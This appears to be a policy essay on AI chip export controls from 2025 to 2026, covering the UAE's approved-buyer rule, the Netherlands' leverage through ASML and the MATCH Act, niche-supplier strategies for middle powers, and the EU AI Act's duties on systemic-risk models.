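The US government has written little about which foreigners may keep using American models, but its rules on chips are much more specific. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Commerce Department published three major sets of terms for foreign buyers, each requiring something different in return.

### Three tiers and a cap

The first set appeared in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, in the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS, the department's export-control bureau, would have required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

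The top tier consisted of 18 allies. They were Canada, twelve European countries (Britain, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland) and five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand). Companies from these countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS kept its strict rules for them. The middle tier contained all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*.

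BIS picked the eighteen countries for their safeguards against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden users) and for how it expected their companies to use AI. The list gave Australia and Italy the same status as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have more leverage, so leverage doesn't explain BIS's choices. Only ten of the EU's 27 members qualified, and those left out included Poland and Portugal.

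The cap on the middle tier used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Each country could install 790 million TPP under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives the same number in H100 equivalents. That works out at about 15,800 TPP per H100, which makes it possible to compare the rule's various limits:

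| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All buyers with ordinary licences together | 790 million by the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave the US security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each approved data-centre company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

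India and Iceland had the same country cap. A country's three-year allowance equaled about 3 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

But the last row of the table shows that a country could exceed its cap. A company that won approval got its own allowance, which did not count against the country's, and several such companies could operate in one country. BIS wrote that the low default would encourage buyers to seek approval. To get it, companies had to accept American security conditions, which are listed in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The conditions covered a company's ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity, and included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Even approved companies' limits were about twelve months behind the cluster size that BIS expected frontier training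 to need.

American cloud companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, but BIS limited how much of their computing power they could put abroad. At least half had to stay in the United States. No more than a quarter could go to countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent to any one country outside that tier.

The framework also introduced the first export control on the weights of closed models, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models and the use of any model over the internet remained exempt. The hospital in Nairobi could have kept using an American chatbot, but Kenya would have needed American approval to host a large training cluster.

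### The offers that replaced it

Nvidia objected at once. The National (2025) quotes the company's head of government affairs calling the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Brookings argued that Washington was creating an artificial chip shortage in the middle-tier countries and then choosing a few American companies to distribute the limited supply. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Donald Trump's administration had signalled by 8 May 2025 that it wanted a simpler rule. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

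BIS took another eighteen months to repeal the rule formally. In the meantime, some exporters may have thought the pause covered more than it did. Mondaq (2026) explains that an older requirement, from November 2023, still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for chips going to its data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS had to issue guidance on this in May 2026.

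With the tiers gone, countries had to negotiate. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. According to Mintz (2025), the agreements were meant partly to secure minerals for chips and data centres, and Malaysia agreed not to impose bans or quotas on critical minerals.

The American AI Exports Program works more like a sales campaign. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* says the government selects and promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, models and related services. The White House order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is also meant to get American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. A country that wants stricter rules for frontier developers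 than Washington does would therefore be buying into a program that promotes rules it considers too weak.

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals through chips and data centres to models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France. Members can expect cooperation on chips, minerals and energy, and some help if China withholds supplies. In return, they align themselves with a framework that, in Brookings' view, Washington uses for its own competition with China.

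Buying countries may also have to stay out of competing initiatives. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and the US initiative. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that its wording could equally cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

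Membership did not protect countries' access to models in June. Japan and South Korea had already signed, but they lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

### What the Gulf states paid, and for what

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both started in the framework's middle tier. Both had money, electricity and empty land, which AI companies were short of. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a state-backed Saudi one, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so either purchase would have used up a country's whole allowance under the old cap.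 Deliveries can lag well behind these limits.

On 10 July 2026, ten days after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, a new rule went much further for the Emirates by letting selected buyers there get advanced chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the reasons, most of which have little to do with AI. The Emirates had helped the United States against Iran and its allies for decades, most recently in Operation Epic Fury. The country was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued its investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion. It had also built an export-control system that BIS trusted, and it hosted an American export-control officer.

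Government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive the chips freely, but state-owned companies cannot. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the regulation, lists the approved companies. Eight are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies are G42 and its affiliate Core42, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again.

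The condition that G42 become an American company goes further than anything in Biden's framework, under which foreign companies had to meet American standards but could remain foreign. If G42 becomes American, the chips will be in the Emirates, but the country's main AI company will be under US law.

Saudi Arabia also has money, power and land, but it did not get a rule of this kind and remains in the group of countries that need licences. The obvious difference is the military and commercial record that BIS credited to the Emirates. A country like Kenya would find such a record even harder to match than a five-gigawatt campus.

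### The rules since November 2026

BIS finally repealed the diffusion framework on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

The main change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this is about 750 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator that later takes on a large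 Chinese customer must ask BIS first. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not disclose its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced chips, citing a high risk of diversion. About 40 countries already needed them, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Emirates kept its list of approved buyers.

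Three of the four countries that signed trade agreements with Trump in Kuala Lumpur have done badly on chips. Malaysia and Thailand now need licences they did not need when they signed, and Cambodia is on the arms-embargo list that Katten reproduces. The agreements may never have promised any chips, so the US has not necessarily broken a promise. But Malaysia gave up its freedom to restrict minerals, one of the few things it could have withheld, and thirteen months later it had received no special treatment in return. China has gained a little, because in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 there case by case (Federal Register 2026).

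The terms could change again soon. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule includes a way to add more countries. *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft that officials floated in March 2026. It would have tied large chip purchases to investment in American infrastructure, similar to terms the Emirates had accepted.

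Biden's and Trump's rules both treat chips abroad more leniently when an American company owns them, though they differ in almost everything else. A country that wants chips quickly will therefore tend to host them in an American company's data centre rather than own them.

### What a host can hold back

Biden's officials conceded in the framework that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead. A government that can offer electricity and permits for those clusters therefore seems to be in a strong position, because both the companies and Washington want what it has.

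Once the building is running, the host has physical control over it, but the operator keeps most of what makes it valuable.

| What the host can do | What that achieves | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect chip imports and electricity use | Shows roughly how many chips are there and how hard they are working | Knowledge of what the chips are computing, and for whom |
| Tax the site or its electricity | Raises money | The choice of where to build next |
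| Cut the power or seize the building | Stops the computing at that site | Copies of the model elsewhere, the customers, and the supply of software and new chips |

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Disclosure mainly helps to catch smuggling, but a government would also need these figures to know about large training runs.

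Cutting the power, the last row, is the most dramatic option and the least useful. The host loses tax revenue and perhaps its own banks' computing, while the operator can move at least some customers to other sites. The host would probably not get another data centre for a long time. Washington could also respond. Brookings expects it to threaten licence conditions on chips if middle powers organise independently, and the November rule already allows for import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

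The host country's bargaining position also weakens over time. In mining, the company's position weakens once it has paid for the mine, because it cannot take the ore body with it. A data-centre owner has also spent money on a building it cannot move, but the chips inside lose much of their value within a few years. The host then needs another shipment, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to allow it.

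This is the difficulty with a proposal to trade fast construction for guaranteed access to models. The host would speed up permits and grid connections, and the developer would reserve some of the site's capacity for local users. The trade can make financial sense. If a data centre earns its operator $80 million a month after running costs, opening it six months sooner than a rival location could is worth $480 million. Reserving 5 percent of the capacity, free of charge, for the host's hospitals and public bodies would cost the operator $4 million a month, so the earlier opening would pay for ten years of it.

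But the host delivers its side of the deal in the first two years and cannot take it back, while the operator has to keep delivering for the other eight. A sensible host would approve the site in stages, so that it always has the next stage to withhold. It would also need the model's developer to sign alongside the cloud company, which can promise computing power but not another firm's model.

Even then, the guarantee would have failed in June, because Lutnick's order applied according to the user's nationality. An Emirati using Fable 5 would have lost access even if the model had been running in Abu Dhabi. The July rule for the Emirates doesn't change this, because it covers chips and military goods and doesn't guarantee access to any model.

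Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three levels of supply risk: a supplier may raise its prices, ration its computing power when it has better uses for it, or cut a country off altogether. Hosting helps most with rationing, because AI can't be stockpiled and reserved machines at home are the closest substitute. It doesn't prevent a cut-off, but a country with machines it controls can at least run an open-weight model on them. Leicht considered a cut-off a nuclear option that would wreck the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. After June that looks too reassuring, because Anthropic was selling Fable 5 worldwide again within three weeks.

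Woodward and Rogoyski also think smaller states can achieve control over running models, but not train them at the leaders' pace. Control over running them requires the country to own or firmly control the machines, and an American company's data centre does not provide that.

Hosting also carries a physical risk. In 2026 strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. An enemy of the United States can reach American computers there far more easily than in Virginia, and the host's own people live next to them. Local companies that moved their systems into such a data centre to keep them nearby may lose service when the country most needs it. A host should count air defence and backup capacity abroad as part of the price, which the operator's construction budget leaves out.

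### Catastrophic risk in the bargains

Biden's framework came closest to addressing catastrophic risk. His administration worried that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. It also wanted time for "the development of safety mitigations" before the weights of the best models and the largest clusters spread around the world. The control on weights served that purpose directly, because a thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere. The conditions for approved data-centre companies, as shown on CustomsMobile, also included a clause on advanced AI training, which made some activities subject to authorisation.

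All these duties fell on the buyer, which had to protect American technology in return for chips. No American developer had to test a model, report an accident or delay a release because a foreign customer asked. The framework also did not cover what developers did in the United States, where most frontier training takes place.

The later deals dropped even this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed the control on weights along with the rest of the framework. The new rule deals with who rents the computers, so a well-run data centre with no Chinese customers satisfies it whatever its tenants are training. The rule for the Emirates mentions chemical and biological items only to relax the restrictions on exporting them there, and its conditions on AI chips concern who receives them. Brookings describes Pax Silica as being about secure supplies.

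Keeping chips from China may reduce some catastrophic risks if it slows a military programme or leaves fewer developers competing to build the most advanced AI. It does not reduce the risk of an accident at an American company, which would hurt the buying countries too.

Host countries have neglected an opportunity to regulate training and internal deployment, which for other buying countries happen under another government's law. When a developer trains or tests a model in Abu Dhabi, Emirati law applies too. The Emirates could require notice before any training run above a certain size, a report within a day if a model breaks out of its test environment, and access for inspectors to the isolation measures on site. Notice and reporting would be a small burden for a developer compared with the benefit of five gigawatts of capacity. The demands would have to stay easy to meet, because a developer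 that disliked them could train elsewhere and use the Gulf only to serve customers.

The United Arab Emirates still has some bargaining power because the US government wants G42 to become an American company by 6 April 2027. Until that happens, the Emirates can attach its own conditions.

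## The Netherlands and ASML: what a supplier can withhold

The Emirates can offer land and electricity, but developers can find both elsewhere. The Netherlands is harder to replace, because only the Dutch company ASML can supply a machine that leading AI chips depend on. If any country without a frontier developer can bargain over how others build frontier AI, the Netherlands should be able to. So far, though, Dutch governments have used their control over ASML's exports mainly to restrict China, and mostly under American pressure.

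### From the machine to the chip

Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory washes away the parts of the coating that the light has softened, etches the silicon underneath, strips off the remaining coating and repeats the process for the next layer.

Printing finer circuits requires light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains in the essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* how the EUV machine makes its light. A laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors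 that only Zeiss can make.

TSMC prints Nvidia's most advanced chips with these machines. A factory without EUV can partly make up for it by exposing each layer several times on a DUV machine. This costs more and yields fewer working chips, but Chinese factories make Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

ASML owes its monopoly partly to the United States. When Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML joined in 1999, when its own European consortium merged with Intel's, and received a licence to the American technology. Trade tensions with Japan kept out ASML's rivals, Nikon and Canon. ASML then bought the leading American lithography company, which held the other licence. Estimates put the total cost of the research at tens of billions of dollars. Canon has tried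 to do without EUV by stamping circuits onto wafers, but its stamps wear out too quickly.

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, puts the price of each EUV machine at more than $220 million and sales of the most advanced systems at around 40 a year. Dylan says ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year. The lower figure may leave out some models.

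### Dutch licensing decisions since 2019

ASML needs a government licence to export the machines on the Dutch control list. The government has nearly always tightened that list soon after the United States acted.

| Date | Dutch decision | What Washington had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China | Pressed The Hague heavily |
| September 2023 | Began requiring licences for the most precise DUV immersion machines | Restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, then struck an unpublished deal with The Hague in January 2023 |
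| January 2024 | Revoked licences for some of those machines | Complained about the number reaching China |
| September 2024 | Extended licensing to less precise immersion machines | Claimed authority over the same machines in October 2023 |
| January 2025 | Added a few more technologies | Issued another round of controls in December 2024 |

The Dutch government said its 2023 export controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of weapons programmes, avoid long-term strategic dependencies and preserve the country's technological lead (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment*). The trade minister cited rising security risks when she announced the 2025 additions (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). But former Dutch and American officials told Dylan that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure, and one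 of the Americans said they acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

The Netherlands did gain time. Its 2023 rules took effect eleven months after the American ones, and it then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Dylan doubts this shows leverage, because the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The volume of sales surprised the Dutch government too.

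The Dutch government is now resisting a further step, the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match American restrictions on China. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the deadline could be extended by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions itself if diplomacy had failed and delay would harm national security. Repairing or updating machines at designated Chinese factories would also require licences, which Commerce would normally refuse. The bill's sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence act.

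The Dutch government told Politico that such reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). But he has avoided a wider break. In June he signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington the same week he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

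### American parts and American rules

ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, but their light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. Some of its inspection tools come from San Jose, and it has a large research base in Connecticut. American designers use American software to design the chips inside its machines.

These ties expose ASML to two American export rules. The "de minimis" rule normally puts a foreign product under US export law only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 Washington cut that share to zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so a single American part was enough. The "foreign direct product rule" covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. The Commerce Department could have applied it to ASML from the start, and one former official called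 it a "pistol on the table".

The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances. Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former US officials Dylan spoke to named Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

That is strong evidence that the threat carried little weight, but it has limits. The Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines from American allies, so the negotiations could not show how Washington would have reacted if they had. Former American officials also have some reason to play down how much they worried about the Dutch. Bond University argues the opposite, that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest with China. This is right in the narrow sense that only the Dutch government can grant ASML a Dutch licence. But Washington can block the same machine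 by cutting off the supply of its light source, so each government has a veto.

### Withholding machines for the sake of AI safety

Suppose the Dutch government announced that it would stop licensing EUV exports until American developers let independent testers examine every new model before its first internal use. The demand would address the risk where it arises. The government might even justify the decision by its existing aims, since AI-aided weapons are among the dangers it would be trying to prevent.

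The embargo would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, companies that have no say over how OpenAI or Anthropic test their models. The developers would be affected much later, because the machines already in the factories would keep printing chips. To illustrate how slow the effect might be, suppose the world's data centres hold 100 units of AI computing power and no chips wear out. Factories add 60 units in the first year, and their output would normally grow by half each year.

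| Computing power in data centres | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 100 | 160 | 250 | 385 |
| No new machines | 100 | 160 | 220 | 280 |
| No new machines and no servicing | 100 | 160 | 190 | 190 |

In the second case, factories keep making 60 units a year. In the third, their output halves in the second year and stops in the third. Even then, developers have almost twice as much computing power as when the embargo began. Their computing power falls only once old chips fail faster than new ones arrive.

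Withdrawing service would hurt chipmakers sooner than withholding new machines, but nobody has tried it with EUV machines. The nearest estimate is for DUV machines in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields at factories there would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, though it gives no source. EUV machines might fail faster, because ASML stations engineers beside its machines and some repairs require skills that engineers can learn only through practice.

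A developer short of chips could also keep training its next model and ration the computing power it sells, so an embargo might affect Dutch hospitals before it affected training. The threat could still have an effect earlier than the table suggests, because investors and chipmakers plan years ahead and would react to the announcement, probably taking their complaints to the US government first.

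ASML would begin losing sales immediately. At $220 million each, 40 to 70 unsold machines a year would mean between $9 billion and $15 billion in lost sales, compared with ASML's total revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025. Sim and colleagues think that losing one of its main markets could, in an extreme case, cause ASML to collapse, because it has few customers and relies on working with them to improve its machines.

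American retaliation could be worse. Washington could stop exports from Cymer, which would prevent ASML from building EUV machines for anyone. It could also retaliate in areas unrelated to chips. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht says Washington might use tariffs, intelligence cooperation and European security, including support for Ukraine, to punish allies for building their own frontier model. The same measures would work against an embargo. Since June, Washington's options also include cutting the Netherlands off from American models.

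Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things to use a chokepoint. The other side must be unable to replace the product easily, must lose more than the middle power does, and must be unable to escalate beyond what the middle power can bear. The Netherlands meets the first condition. It might meet the second if losses are measured in dollars, but hardly if they are measured relative to the size of each economy. The third condition is the main obstacle, and new Dutch export rules would not remove it.

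Smaller demands are more likely to succeed. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want Dutch cooperation, and the bill directs Washington to negotiate for it before turning to coercion. The Netherlands could agree to some restrictions on China in return for a promise of equal treatment in access to American models, or for a role in testing them. This would cost ASML some of its sales to China, which made up 29 percent of its total in 2025 by Zhang's figure and 33 percent by IO+'s, and which ASML expects to make up about 20 percent in 2026. Because Washington could impose the restrictions anyway, it would make concessions only for what cooperation adds, such as Dutch help with enforcement and less reason for ASML to design out American parts.

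The Dutch government could also attach reporting requirements to each export licence. A chipmaker that wanted new EUV machines might have to report how many AI chips it produces and for which designers. This would be a small burden for the chipmaker and would help governments anticipate large increases in training capacity, but it would not show them what developers do with the chips.

### Retaliation in the Nexperia dispute

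The Nexperia case shows how another government can respond to a Dutch decision about chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. The government feared that Wingtech would move technology, money and equipment abroad. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

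China responded with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese operations, which disrupted shipments and threatened chip supplies worldwide. Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reports that after talks China agreed to let supplies resume and the Netherlands suspended its order. This happened in November 2025, about two months after the intervention.

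The government's retreat did not return Wingtech's voting rights, because the court's measures stayed in place. Nexperia's Chinese units have not obeyed its head office since October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that they have since been approving Chinese wafer suppliers to replace deliveries from Europe. A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in the units until August 2029. In November 2026 a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

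Nexperia's chips are ordinary, so China could replace them far more easily than it could replace ASML's machines. But the two companies are in a similar legal position. Dutch law applied to Nexperia's head office and Chinese law to its factories in China, just as American law applies to ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. Beijing needed power over only one part of Nexperia to make the whole dispute expensive, including for carmakers that were not involved in it.

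China may respond more forcefully to the MATCH Act than it did to the new Dutch controls in 2023, when it mostly protested. IO+ expects China to further limit raw material exports to Europe and the United States. In 2026, China also adopted decrees that allow heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore face punishment from one government for doing what the other requires.

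### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could disrupt AI computing sooner than the Netherlands could by withholding their products. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes beside them, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and toolmaking equipment. Chipmakers can use a lithography machine for years, but data-centre builders need continuous deliveries of chips and memory. If TSMC stopped shipping, they would run short within months.

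But each of these suppliers relies on the others. War on the Rocks points out that TSMC needs all of ASML's machines, German lasers and optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. By withholding chips, Taiwan would also be threatening the United States, which it relies on for protection against China. South Korea has chosen to work with Washington for now. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes this alignment as a way for Seoul to build industrial and geopolitical leverage. Japan faces the same 150-day deadline as the Netherlands under the MATCH Act.

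The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, relays a proposal for supplier countries to pool ASML, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy when negotiating access to American models. Pooling would make it harder to replace or punish one supplier at a time, but the threat to withhold supplies would work only if every member accepted the losses described above.

### Whether a consumer nation could acquire a niche

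Several think tanks advise countries without such a position to build one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists specialisation as one of four possible strategies. It suggests that a government audit its supply chains, concentrate investment in one or two areas, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trade its speciality for long-term access to models or computing power. It cites DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a warning. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

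The record on time and cost is discouraging. ASML opened in 1984 with the Dutch government's help, and subsidies covered about half of its early research budget. It began investing in EUV around 1996, and by 2019, about 23 years later, its machines were important enough for governments to block a sale. A country that started in 2027 and took as long would finish in 2050. It would also need some luck. ASML got its licence because the US government trusted it more than its Japanese rivals.

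Countries can enter younger industries more quickly. Sim and colleagues favour parts for quantum computers, where Finland is strong in cooling systems and Germany in lasers. No design dominates yet, and public orders can still attract companies, as when a German government body bought a €67 million system from a British firm. Among consumer nations, Australia has relevant research and hardware. But large, reliable quantum computers are unlikely before 2030, and nobody knows whether AI developers will need them.

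Brookings sees the most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI, such as robots and factory systems. Leicht likewise recommends industries that turn cheap machine intelligence into goods, and thinks Italy has a fair share of the necessary capacity. A country with that capacity could start within months because its factories already exist. However, these industries use AI models after they are built. Refusing to supply robots would therefore reduce the profit from AI without stopping a dangerous training run, and Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably supply them instead.

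Kenya's options are narrower. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists minerals, cheap energy and refined local data as possible sources of leverage. Energy puts Kenya in the same position as a data-centre host, and minerals help only a country that has a large share of something scarce. Data is easy to sell but hard to withhold afterwards, because the developer keeps a copy unless the country requires the developer to work with it on local machines.

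Any country that succeeds then risks being replaced as a supplier. Stanford FSI calls supply leverage a "depreciating asset" that may work only once before customers find someone else. guywj's *The Limits of Leverage* compares it to a bee sting, because using the weapon destroys it. China's experience shows that the pressure to find a replacement is strong, but that developing one can take years. By December 2025 China had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, according to ORF Middle East, but six years after losing access to ASML's machines it still had no commercially viable one. American chipmakers would have more money and better suppliers for a similar effort, and Leicht expects Washington to want production at home in any case.

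A newcomer's product would almost certainly be easier to replace than an EUV machine. If its government threatened to withhold the product in the early years, customers might never come to depend on it. The government would do better to bargain before the first large contract, when the buyer still wants the supplier to expand. It could then offer reliable deliveries in return for access to models or a say in how developers test them. Leicht also advises bargaining early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

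Safety would have to compete with other demands in those talks. Stanford FSI finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely address shared catastrophic threats, and Chatham House advises seeking access to models rather than limits on how developers build them. Even a country that succeeds as a niche supplier could therefore end up better connected but no safer. Italy, Australia and Kenya will have to negotiate as customers over the models of the next few years.

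## The EU AI Act: conditions for entering a large market

Italy has an advantage over Australia and Kenya because it buys AI as part of a market of about 450 million people. The European Union makes product rules for its 27 members, and its AI Act puts safety duties on any company that offers the most capable models in the EU. The Netherlands and Germany, both EU members, are part of the chip supply chain, but under the Act the EU can withhold only access to its market.

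### Duties on the most capable models

The Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

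The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which according to the law firm Steptoe are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If one H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would pass the EU threshold in about a month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

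The legal definition of systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* shows. Providers of these models have four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
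- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack

Publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Under the Code's safety chapter, each developer writes a framework setting out which risks it will test for, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. Before releasing a model, the developer files a report on it with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

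One commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever manages a risk should therefore not be the only person checking it. The people in these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

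The chapter's main weakness is that the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but the Code gives it no fixed limit to enforce. Incident reporting also has gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's and California's rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone.

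Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*). It must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way. Christoph adds that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

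### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

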